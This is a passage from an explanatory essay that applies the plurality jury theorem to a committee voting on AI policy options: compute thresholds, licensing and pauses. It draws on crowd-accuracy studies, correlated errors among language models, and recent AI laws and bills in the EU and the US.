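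With several options, competence has more possible values. In Goodin and Estlund's example, a split of 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent means that competence is either about 0.40 or no more than about 0.30. The committee's split of 44, 32 and 25 means that competence is roughly 0.44, 0.32 or 0.25, depending on which proposal is correct. These values are rougher than they would be for a national electorate because the committee is small.

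Goodin and Estlund thought that narrowing voters' competence to a few possible values helped, especially after a landslide. We usually assume that people who tell us things are right more often than wrong, and we could assume the same of voters. After a vote of 70 to 30 this seems easy to accept, because the alternative is that voters are right only 30 per cent of the time. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9 it is hardly more credible than the alternative. Goodin and Estlund counted this difference as an advantage over the original theorem, in which a majority of 51 per cent in a huge electorate is almost as conclusive as one of 70 per cent.

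This argument depends mostly on the charitable assumption, which is harder to justify when there are more options. With 12 options, a winner might have 12 per cent of the vote and each of the others 8 per cent. Competence is then 0.12 if the winner is the right option and 0.08 if it isn't, and both seem low. Goodin and Estlund answered that if the options dropped out one by one, and the supporters of each divided among the remaining options in the existing proportions, the last round would be a vote of 60 to 40. By the same method, the committee's 44 to 32 becomes about 58 to 42. However, supporters of a pause may not divide in those proportions. They might well prefer licensing to a compute threshold, since licensing would let officials stop a model altogether.

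We could learn much more from the shares if we had the three-row table. With it, we could calculate that a split of 44 for the compute threshold, 32 for licensing and 25 for the pause is about 70 times as likely if the compute threshold is correct as if licensing is, and about 160 times as likely as if the pause is. This is true even though the members fail the competence condition when the compute threshold is correct. To fill in such a table, someone would have to watch people vote on many similar questions and find out afterwards which answers were right.

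### Questions with known answers

In the television program *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a contestant who is unsure which of four answers is right can poll the studio audience or telephone a friend. Shermer (2004), in *Common Sense*, reported that the audience was right 91 per cent of the time and the friends, or "experts", only 65 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence for plurality voting than they seem, because the two groups answered different questions, and Shermer acknowledged that contestants tend to ask the audience about easier ones.

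In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from dog breeds to civil rights, to 1,707 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. On average, more than 100 people answered each question, without seeing anyone else's response. For 30 of the topics, respondents chose from a list of answers, and the most popular one counted as the group's answer. It was right on 72 per cent of the questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

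With that many voters, the most popular answer is usually the one a typical respondent was most likely to choose. The competence condition therefore held, at least on average across respondents, for about seven in ten questions. On most of the others, people were probably more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one. The overall result is encouraging for plurality voting, but the researchers had tried to leave out questions that nobody could become good at answering, and we don't know whether the choice between licensing and a pause is one of those.

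Simoiu and colleagues also found that the group's answer to a single multiple-choice question ranked, on average, at the 60th percentile of individual accuracy. Over a topic of 20 questions, the group ranked at the 87th percentile, because individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next. On some topics, however, the same people did well throughout. When people estimated countries' populations, for example, strong respondents consistently beat the group's median estimate. A committee that votes once on AI policy gets only the smaller, single-question advantage, while a parliament that voted on hundreds of technical questions could expect the larger one.

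Some questions have popular wrong answers that experts in the crowd can recognise but can't outvote. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, this problem arises when a question needs specialized knowledge. Drazen Prelec of MIT, with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, published a method for dealing with it in 2017. According to MIT News, the researchers ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how popular each answer will be. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

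The three-row table shows why this can work. A member who knew the table but had no idea which proposal was correct would predict 33 per cent for the pause, 40 for licensing and 27 for the compute threshold. If the compute threshold is correct, it gets 30 per cent and loses to licensing, but it is the only proposal to exceed its prediction. Each of the other two is likewise the only one to exceed its prediction when it is correct. The method needs each option to attract more votes when it is right than when it is wrong, and voters who fail the competence condition can still meet this requirement. It also needs members who can predict their colleagues' votes well, since the compute threshold exceeds its prediction by only 3 points. Simoiu and colleagues noted that in earlier research simple counting often did as well as more elaborate methods.

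Researchers can easily repeat such tests with language models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered the same 150 questions 16 times each, and a model's most common answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the model's other answers in 43 per cent of cases. In the other 57 per cent, no way of counting the votes could have found the right answer, because the model never gave it.

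*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) covers 198 harder science problems, which two small models usually got wrong. Voting among a model's own answers raised its average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for the other, but lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the problems for the first model and 65.7 per cent for the second. We would expect this pattern if the right answer was the most likely one on a minority of problems, where voting helped a great deal, and some wrong answer was more likely on most of the others. A group's good average record over many questions therefore doesn't show that it meets the competence condition on the next one.

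### Errors with a common source

Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. On questions that some models got wrong, an average of 87 per cent of the models that erred chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

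If 87 per cent of a voter's mistakes go to one option, then by the formula c/(1 + c) she must be right more than about 47 per cent of the time, however many options there are. For this kind of question, the competence condition is nearly as demanding as Condorcet's. Mistakes may concentrate on one option partly because it is popular. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the wrong answers of 22 models to multiple-choice questions leaned towards options with more Wikipedia page views. Committee members who err might also lean towards the proposal they have heard most about, although a study of language models is only weak evidence for that.

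Shared mistakes also make a group behave like a smaller one. Suppose that each voter is right with probability p and that the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the variance we would get from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to a model that attempts each mathematics problem eight times. At a correlation of 0.3, the eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Different instructions, such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first", were meant to make the attempts less alike, but they didn't. A committee of 101 with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to about nine independent voters, while detecting a 5-point lead takes about 810. Adding members can't make up the difference,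 because at this correlation a committee of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent voters.

The effective number describes how much the vote shares vary, and a group with a low effective number can still be right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in votes between two options, the probability that the majority of a very large group is wrong equals the probability that shared influences push the voters' chance of being right below one half.

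Under plurality rule, shared influences can put a rival ahead of the correct option. Suppose again that the hearings are sound in 80 per cent of cases, and that in those cases each member chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and its closest rival with probability 0.35. When the hearings are misleading, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45. On average the correct option still leads, by 0.38 to 0.37, but a very large committee would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

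The correlation between errors can also depend on which answer is right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It found that shared errors keep the risk of a wrong decision from vanishing even in a large panel, and that they can change how many approving votes the panel should require when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection. Plurality rule sets no minimum number of votes, so it can't be adjusted in this way.

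Voters may also copy one another. Braha and de Aguiar (2025) modeled this with a population in which some people never change their minds and everyone else repeatedly either keeps their view or adopts that of another person picked at random. The fixed voters represent the independent information. If the others consulted only the fixed voters, a large group would behave like an ordinary independent electorate. Because they also copy each other, the vote shares never settle near particular values, however large the population.

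Suppose eight fixed voters support the correct option, seven support its closest rival and five support the third option, so that a single independent voter would be right with probability 0.40. Braha and de Aguiar's formulas put the correct option's long-run chance of winning a very large plurality vote between 0.41 and 0.605. The upper bound is its chance of beating the closest rival alone. With ten times as many fixed voters in the same proportions, its chance of winning rises to about 0.79, so the number of independent sources matters more than the number of people who repeat them. The paper's simple guarantee that the group does better than a single voter doesn't apply here, because it requires more than half the fixed voters to support the correct option and only 40 per cent do.

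Simoiu and colleagues measured the effect of copying by showing one group of respondents the three most popular answers so far before they answered each multiple-choice question. The share of questions on which the most popular answer was right fell from 72 to 67 per cent. When the first few people answered badly, later respondents followed them and the group didn't recover. Showing people the three latest answers, or the three most confident ones, made no significant difference. A committee that publishes a running count during the ballot would be taking a similar risk.

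A voting result can sometimes show that the votes had a common source. Only two senators voted against the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorized US military action in Southeast Asia. It is hard to believe that senators were almost certain to be right about such a question, or almost certain to be wrong. Goodin and Estlund concluded that the senators had all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's account of events. Similarly, if the 44 members who chose the compute threshold were exactly the members of the governing party, we would suspect that the figure reflected the party's number of seats and not its judgment.

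### What voters know about AI policy

Goodin and Estlund observed that surveys find voters "woefully ill-informed" about most public affairs, and AI policy is more technical than most. A researcher could ask people what a compute threshold is, whether their country requires a license to train an AI model, or roughly how much computation the largest models use. The answers would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether the competence condition holds, because that depends on how votes divide between the correct option and each rival.

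Voters' factual knowledge doesn't determine whether they choose well. Goodin and Estlund mentioned the possibility of "low-information rationality", in which people who know few facts still choose sensibly, perhaps by following a group they have reason to trust. A voter who has never heard of training computation might follow a safety engineer she trusts and choose correctly. Voters with the same knowledge scores can also make different mistakes. Suppose that members of two committees all answer 60 per cent of a researcher's questions correctly and choose the right policy with probability 0.35. A committee whose mistakes split 0.33 and 0.32 between the two rival policies meets the condition, but one whose mistakes split 0.40 and 0.25 doesn't, because its members are more likely to choose one of the wrong policies than the right one.

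Experts would presumably score better, and they might well be better judges. But experts who trained in the same departments, worked for the same few companies and read the same papers could easily favor the same wrong option, and a panel of them would then have far fewer independent opinions than members. Polling experts on which policy they prefer gives estimates of their vote probabilities but doesn't show which probability belongs to the correct option. Goodin and Estlund found the same difficulty with election results.

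Some parts of the question eventually have answers. Members could predict how many developers would apply for licenses in the first year, how many models would exceed a given compute threshold, or whether companies would move their training abroad, and a researcher could score the predictions later. The scores would show whether members err independently and whether their mistakes favor one policy, but only for the factual part of the choice, not the moral part.

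## Whether compute thresholds, licensing and pauses exclude one another

Several AI laws and bills combine two or all three of compute thresholds, licensing and pauses. The examples so far have instead treated them as rivals, and the competence condition compares the correct option with its rivals.

### Why the theorem needs rivals

In List and Goodin's model, each voter casts one vote and exactly one option is correct. Suppose the best policy is to require a license for every model above a compute threshold, but the ballot lists compute thresholds and licensing as separate options. A committee member who knows the best policy can vote for only one part of it. If both options count as correct, the competence condition contradicts itself, because it requires her to be more likely to vote for the compute threshold than for licensing, and also the reverse. If neither counts as correct, the theorem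 does not apply.

We could weaken the condition to require only that a member is more likely to vote for each half than for the pause. A large committee would then almost certainly choose one of the two halves. But a plurality vote has only one winner, so the committee would adopt either a compute threshold without a license requirement, or a license requirement without deciding which models need a license.

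A question about several policies can have a single correct answer even if a government could adopt them all. For example, the committee could ask which of the three policies would reduce risk the most if it could adopt only one. That question has one right answer unless two policies tie for first, but the answer may be a poor guide to what the committee should do. Suppose a compute threshold with reporting duties is worth 5 points, licensing 4 and a pause 3. A pause followed by licensing is worth 10, because the pause gives the new licensing office time to hire staff and write its tests, and no other combination is worth more than 9. A committee that answered correctly would pick the compute threshold, which is not part of the best plan.

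This problem disappears if the options exclude one another, since the committee can then adopt only one. Whether the three policies exclude one another depends on what they require in practice.

### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is a number that determines which models a rule applies to. The rule itself has to come from elsewhere in the law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model poses no such risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers don't need permission to release such a model, but the Commission can later demand that they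 restrict or withdraw it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a report on the model by the day of release and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The plan must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the company still makes that decision.

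New York's RAISE Act covers the same models. Its original version applied only if the computation also cost more than $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. From January 1, 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will have the heaviest duties.

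All three laws let a developer train and release a model without asking permission first. Legislators could have attached a license requirement or a ban to the same compute thresholds.

### What licensing does

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI models. Licensed companies would have to test models before release and report incidents.

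Two years later the senators took a different approach in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

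The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found. The bill sets no passing grade and includes no step at which an official approves or refuses a release. A developer that took part in the tests, answered every request and received an alarming report could apparently release its system the next day. The bill mentions licensing only as a topic for a plan that the department would have to send Congress within 360 days.

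Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) nevertheless described the bill as an approval framework that would keep a model off the market until it met required safety criteria. If a trade publication can describe a testing program that way, committee members may well take "licensing" on a ballot to include one. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on the bill a year later. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

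Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but hasn't yet introduced as a bill, is closer to licensing in the usual sense. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. High-risk systems would also need to be tested in isolated government facilities and then federally approved before release.

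This framework licenses companies and systems separately, and neither license depends on a compute threshold. A licensing rule can instead select companies by their value or systems by their risk. The framework doesn't define "AI company", which leaves open who would need a charter.

The word "licensing" can also refer to licenses for auditors. The Frontier Act is a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess AI companies.

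Licensing also differs from a power to block models. A license requires a developer to wait for government approval, while a blocking power lets it go ahead until the government stops it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a blocking power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft with a narrow one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

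The difference matters most when the government is slow or short of staff. If the office never reviewed a model, licensing would stop it, while a blocking power would let it through.

### What a pause does

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and a system of audits and certification. The best-known call for a pause therefore included much of what supporters of thresholds and licensing want.

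The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement gave no end date, whereas the 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause.

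A pause also needs a definition of what must stop. "More powerful than GPT-4" and "superintelligence" both leave room for argument about how to measure power. Defining the pause by training compute is one way to avoid that argument. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put somewhat smaller runs under monitoring. In this draft, the compute threshold and the pause are the same rule, so a committee member who supported the treaty could vote for either option as an accurate description of it.

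Some people want to slow AI development without halting it. WLRN reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. They could plausibly favor any of the committee's three options as a way to slow development.

### Schemes that combine them

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 combines a pause with licensing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, and then require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. According to the sponsors'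 press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The pause is partly meant to support the licensing system, because it lasts until officials are ready to review models. If the committee's ballot listed the pause and licensing as alternatives, a supporter of this bill could vote for only half of it.

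The Frontier Act would combine mandatory outside audits of developers with a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would also require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks and report incidents.

Saxena's account of the bill's origins also shows how legislators handle such choices. Obernolte and Trahan divided a single 269-page draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the House committee responsible for its subject. Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for one floor vote, and nobody proposed that the bills compete and only the most popular one pass.

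By December 2026, none of these federal proposals had become law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act, possibly without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

The table sets out what some of these laws and proposals would do.

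| Law or proposal | Which models or companies | What the developer must do | Whether work may go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes, unless the Commission intervenes |
| California's SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ | Publish reports, report incidents | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Systems above 10²⁶ | Join federal tests, hand over information | Yes, but no release without taking part |
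| National AI Charter Act | AI companies and high-risk systems | Obtain a charter, and approval before each high-risk release | Yes, with approval |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The most advanced systems | Obtain approval before deployment, once rules exist | No, until rules exist |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁴ | Refrain from training | No |

The policies on the committee's ballot settle different questions. A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, licensing sets what their developers must do first, and a pause determines whether the work may continue. A complete law must address all three, so the committee doesn't have to choose between a compute threshold and licensing.

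Pauses and licensing come closer to excluding each other, because the government can't ban and permit the same training run at the same time. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both because they apply at different times.

### Votes for a "main approach"

A defender of the committee's ballot could say that this takes the labels too literally. Members know that any law needs several parts, so when they vote for licensing, they mean that it should be the main approach, supported by a compute threshold or a temporary pause. Only one approach can be the main one, so the options do exclude one another.

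This is a sensible reply, and people do understand each other this way in everyday politics. Voting theory, however, requires every member to put the same scheme under the same label. Suppose that 36 members want developers of models above 10²⁶ operations only to notify the government. Another 40 want these developers to obtain a license, and 25 want a halt. The first group will vote for the compute threshold and the last for the pause. The 40 want both a compute threshold and a license, so they have to decide which is the main part.

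If 32 of the 40 members choose licensing and eight choose the compute threshold, the committee's original result stands, with 44 votes for the compute threshold, 32 for licensing and 25 for the pause. If all 40 choose licensing, it wins by 40 votes to 36. The compute threshold wins if at least three of the 40 regard it as the main part. The members hold the same views on AI policy in every case, so the result depends on how a few of them use a word.

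The Sanders-Casar bill shows how hard it can be to put a policy in one category, because several labels for it would be accurate. One member might call it a pause, because it would start with one, and another might call it licensing, because most advanced systems would permanently need approval. The sponsors named it after a third element, its ban on superintelligence.

The committee could replace "main" with a more exact term. If "main" means the policy Parliament should take up first, only one can come first, but members would be voting on the timetable. If it means the policy with the largest effect on risk, members would have to agree on what the rest of the law contains, since the effect of a license depends on which models need one. Either way, the ballot has to specify the models covered, the step the rule applies to (such as starting a training run or releasing a model), the period,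 and the other duties that stay in force whichever option wins.

It also has to specify how the license works. Licensing is the same as notification if the office approves every application on arrival, and it is effectively a pause if no developer can meet the safety standard. Members who had the lenient version in mind would be voting for a very different policy from those who had the impossible one in mind, but their votes would be counted together.

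### A menu that does exclude

A committee can make the options mutually exclusive by fixing the compute threshold and voting on what happens above it. For example, it could choose one national rule for all training runs that start in 2027 or 2028 and will use more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned fine-tuning.

- **Notify.** The developer files a description of the run with a government office and may start at once.
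- **License.** The developer files the same description and may start only after the office approves it. The office must decide within 90 days and must approve any run that meets a published safety standard, which the committee attaches to the ballot.
- **Stop.** No developer may start such a run before the end of 2028, whatever it files.

Duties after training begins, such as reporting incidents, are the same under all three options. If they differed, a member might vote to stop because she wanted better incident reports.

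To check that the options exclude one another, consider a developer whose run meets the standard.

| Rule | Papers filed, no decision yet | Run approved |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | May start | May start (approval is unnecessary) |
| License | May not start | May start |
| Stop | May not start | May not start |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so a legislator who tried to combine any two of the rules would face a case in which one allowed the run and the other forbade it. The label "notify" has to mean notification only, because a developer that applies for a license has also notified the government.

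The options would no longer exclude one another if the committee relaxed their details. It could require notification above 10²⁶ operations and a license above 10²⁷, much as the draft treaty regulates smaller runs less strictly than larger ones. It could pause all runs in 2027 and license them in 2028, the same order as in the Sanders-Casar bill. Jayapal's framework would let states adopt stricter protections, so a national duty to notify and a state license could apply to the same run. To keep the options exclusive, the ballot has to state that one rule applies to every run above the line, for the whole period and in every state. This restriction will frustrate a member who thinks one of these mixtures is best, and she may be right that it is.

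With this menu, the committee's members no longer have to decide which part of their policy is the main one. The 36, 40 and 25 members from the earlier example vote to notify, license and stop, and licensing wins. The vote is now weak evidence about a definite question. If each member's probabilities of voting for the three options matched those shares, the gap between the leading two would be about 4 percentage points, and by the earlier formula licensing would need about 1,300 voters, not 101, to win 95 per cent of the time.

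The options on the new menu run from lenient to strict, which also changes how members are likely to err. If notifying is correct, a member who gets it wrong will more often choose licensing than stopping, since licensing is the smaller mistake. Suppose 80 per cent of the mistakes go that way. By the formula c/(1 + c), members must then be right more than 44 per cent of the time to meet the competence condition. If licensing is correct and the mistakes divide evenly between the lenient side and the strict side, members need to be right only more than a third of the time. So a committee could be competent enough to choose licensing when it is correct, but not to choose notifying or stopping when one of those is correct.

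The committee's ballot is more precise but covers less. It leaves out the release of models, runs below 10²⁶ operations and the safety standard an applicant should have to meet, though that standard may be the part of licensing a member cares about most.

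## Whether the list contains the right policy

The options on the ballot of notifying, licensing and stopping are distinct because some policies are left out. A member might think that developers should notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and obtain a license for runs above 10²⁷. That rule isn't on the ballot, so if it is the best policy, the committee will adopt a worse one however its members vote.

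The plurality jury theorem requires that the list of options contain the correct one. List and Goodin assumed this by taking the options as given. A list of three named policies may leave out the correct one, but a yes-or-no question about licensing can't, because every policy either includes licensing or doesn't.

### Possible, feasible and listed policies

To check whether a ballot is exhaustive, we have to decide which policies to compare it with. The longest list contains every policy a government could write down. A shorter one contains the feasible policies, which the government has the legal powers, money, staff and time to carry out. The ballot is usually much shorter than either. The best policy can differ from list to list, as these invented scores show.

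| Policy | Score | Feasible | On the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt that every country obeys | 10 | no | no |
| Notify above 10²⁶, license above 10²⁷ | 8 | yes | no |
| License above 10²⁶ | 6 | yes | yes |
| Notify above 10²⁶ | 5 | yes | yes |
| Stop above 10²⁶ until the end of 2028 | 3 | yes | yes |

The worldwide halt is the best conceivable policy, but one national parliament can't bring it about. The best feasible policy is the two-level rule, and the best policy on the ballot is licensing.

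No ballot could list every possible policy. The committee's version of licensing has a compute threshold, a period, a deadline for decisions and a safety standard. With only five settings for each, licensing alone gives 5⁴ = 625 different policies.

The feasible policies are a better standard, because the committee wants to know what to do. But members may disagree about what counts as feasible. A common definition is that a policy is feasible only if Parliament would pass it. Under that definition, the correct option depends on how people vote, while the theorem requires a standard that doesn't depend on votes. Every member could privately think the two-level rule is best but leave it off the ballot because she expects the others to reject it. It is safer to judge feasibility by powers, money and time.

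### When the right option is missing

List's proof of the second proposition relies only on each voter being more likely to choose the correct option than any other, not on that option being correct. So by the law of large numbers, the listed option that each voter is most likely to choose is almost certain to win a large vote, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the two-level rule is the correct option, and the first column below shows how members would vote if it were on the ballot. If the chair leaves it off, three quarters of its supporters vote for licensing instead and the rest vote for notification.

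| Option | Probability of each vote, full ballot | Probability of each vote, two-level rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level rule | 0.40 | – |
| Notify | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| License | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stop | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the full ballot, a committee of 101 chooses the two-level rule with a probability of about 0.96. With the shorter ballot, it chooses licensing with a probability of about 0.94, and an electorate of 1,001 is almost certain to do the same. Licensing was only the third most popular option on the full ballot. Its win also looks more decisive than a win for the right policy would have, because its expected vote share is half, compared with 40 per cent for the two-level rule on the full ballot.

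A clear win doesn't show that the list is complete, because members whose first choice is missing usually vote for the closest option, and they often agree about which one that is. If all 101 members thought the two-level rule best and licensing second best, and the list left out the two-level rule, licensing would win by 101 votes to none. A clear win would suggest a complete list if members who couldn't find the right answer scattered their votes evenly.

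A decisive result is evidence that the list is complete only if that result is more likely with a complete list than with an incomplete one. Suppose members would vote for licensing, notifying and stopping with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 both when licensing is the best feasible policy and when the best policy is missing from the list. A count of 51, 35 and 15 is then equally likely in both cases, so a member who thought before the vote that the list had a 60 per cent chance of being complete should still think so afterwards. More voters wouldn't help, because any count would still be equally likely in both cases.

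### Choosing the best on the list

The committee could instead ask, "Which of these three policies is best?" The list then contains the correct answer by definition, and the theorem applies if the voters meet its other assumptions.

The answer can only be as good as the list, however. The gap between the best feasible policy and the policy that wins has two parts:

best feasible − winner = (best feasible − best listed) + (best listed − winner).

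The first part of the loss depends on who drew up the ballot, and the second part depends on the voters. In the example, leaving out the two-level rule loses 8 − 6 = 2 points. The voters' mistakes lose about 0.05 points on average, since they choose notification over licensing about one time in 20 and lose one point when they do. Adding voters brings the second part close to zero but doesn't change the first. If the chair had added the two-level rule to the ballot, the expected loss from all causes would have been about 0.1 points.

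Riker's worry about whoever sets the agenda applies here too. A chair who understood the theorem could welcome a large, competent electorate, because she could draw up a list on which the option she wanted was the best, and the voters would reliably pick it.

It is still worth asking whether a vote picks the best policy on the list. A legislature has to act on the drafts it has, and a committee that reliably picks the best of three has done something useful. The case for asking is stronger when people other than the chair can add to the list, for example if any ten members can put a policy on the ballot.

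The jury theorem's guarantee is weakest when every listed policy is worse than the existing law. If the existing law scores 7 and the best listed policy, licensing, scores 6, a competent committee will almost certainly replace the law with licensing. A government can always leave the law alone, so the ballot can always include "no change", which ensures that its best option is at least as good as the existing law.

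### Adding "none of these"

The committee could instead keep the original question and add a fourth option, "none of these". The list is then exhaustive, because either one of the three policies is correct or none is. But if "none of these" wins, the committee learns that it should look elsewhere and still has no policy to adopt.

Voters may also find it hard to recognise when "none of these" is correct. If everyone who favors the two-level rule votes for "none of these", that option gets each vote with probability 0.40 and wins about 96 per cent of the time in a committee of 101. But some of those members might favor the two-level rule only when they see it on a ballot. Suppose half of them would never have thought of it and would vote for licensing instead. The probabilities become 0.40 for licensing, 0.25 for notifying, 0.20 for "none of these" and 0.15 for stopping, and licensing now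 wins about 96 per cent of the time. The competence condition is hard to meet here because members have to notice that a policy nobody has described to them would be better than the three listed.

Some unlisted variation will nearly always be slightly better than anything on the ballot. For example, the best feasible deadline for a license decision might be 80 days, while the ballot lists 90. "None of these" would therefore nearly always be correct, and a vote for it would tell the committee very little.

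A more useful wording is "reject all three, keep the present law and ask for new proposals within six months". The committee can do this, and members can compare it with the other options. Its value depends on what the new proposals would contain. A member who expects the two-level rule, worth 8, and subtracts 1 point for the delay would vote to reject, since 7 is more than licensing's 6. A colleague who also subtracts 1 point but expects nothing better than a 6.5 would vote for licensing, even if she agrees that none of the three listed policies is the best feasible one.

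### The European Commission's options for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) compared policy options for the law that became the AI Act. A first version in July 2020 had four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). By April 2021 the Commission had five, which it compared with a baseline of no new EU law.

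- **Option 1.** An EU law setting up a voluntary labelling scheme.
- **Option 2.** Separate rules for particular sectors, made as the need arose.
- **Option 3.** One EU law for all sectors, with requirements in proportion to risk.
- **Option 3+.** Option 3, plus codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk.
- **Option 4.** One EU law with mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk.

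The Commission chose option 3+. None of the five options included the extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the rule that now matters most to the largest developers. Negotiators added that compute threshold in 2023, after ChatGPT drew attention to such models. Option 4 would have covered these models, but only by regulating everything else as well. A careful official in 2021 might have thought the list complete, and "none of these" would probably have received few votes, because hardly anyone was proposing the missing rule.

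Options 3 and 3+ overlap, since option 3+ contains all of option 3. They exclude each other only if option 3 means a law without the codes. Nobody voted on the list in the theorem's sense. Officials compared the options and the Commission picked one, although the public could comment on the first version until September 2020. The European Parliament and the member states later voted on a text they had amended.

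### Four scenarios from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organises its research questions around four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development and later agree to halt it. In "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another's AI projects through sabotage and deterrence. Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt" and judge that each of the other scenarios carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

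A vote by AI experts among these scenarios would be hard to interpret. Each scenario results from the actions of several governments, so no committee could adopt "Threat of Sabotage" the way it could adopt licensing. Some experts might also vote for the scenario they thought most likely, and others for the one they thought best.

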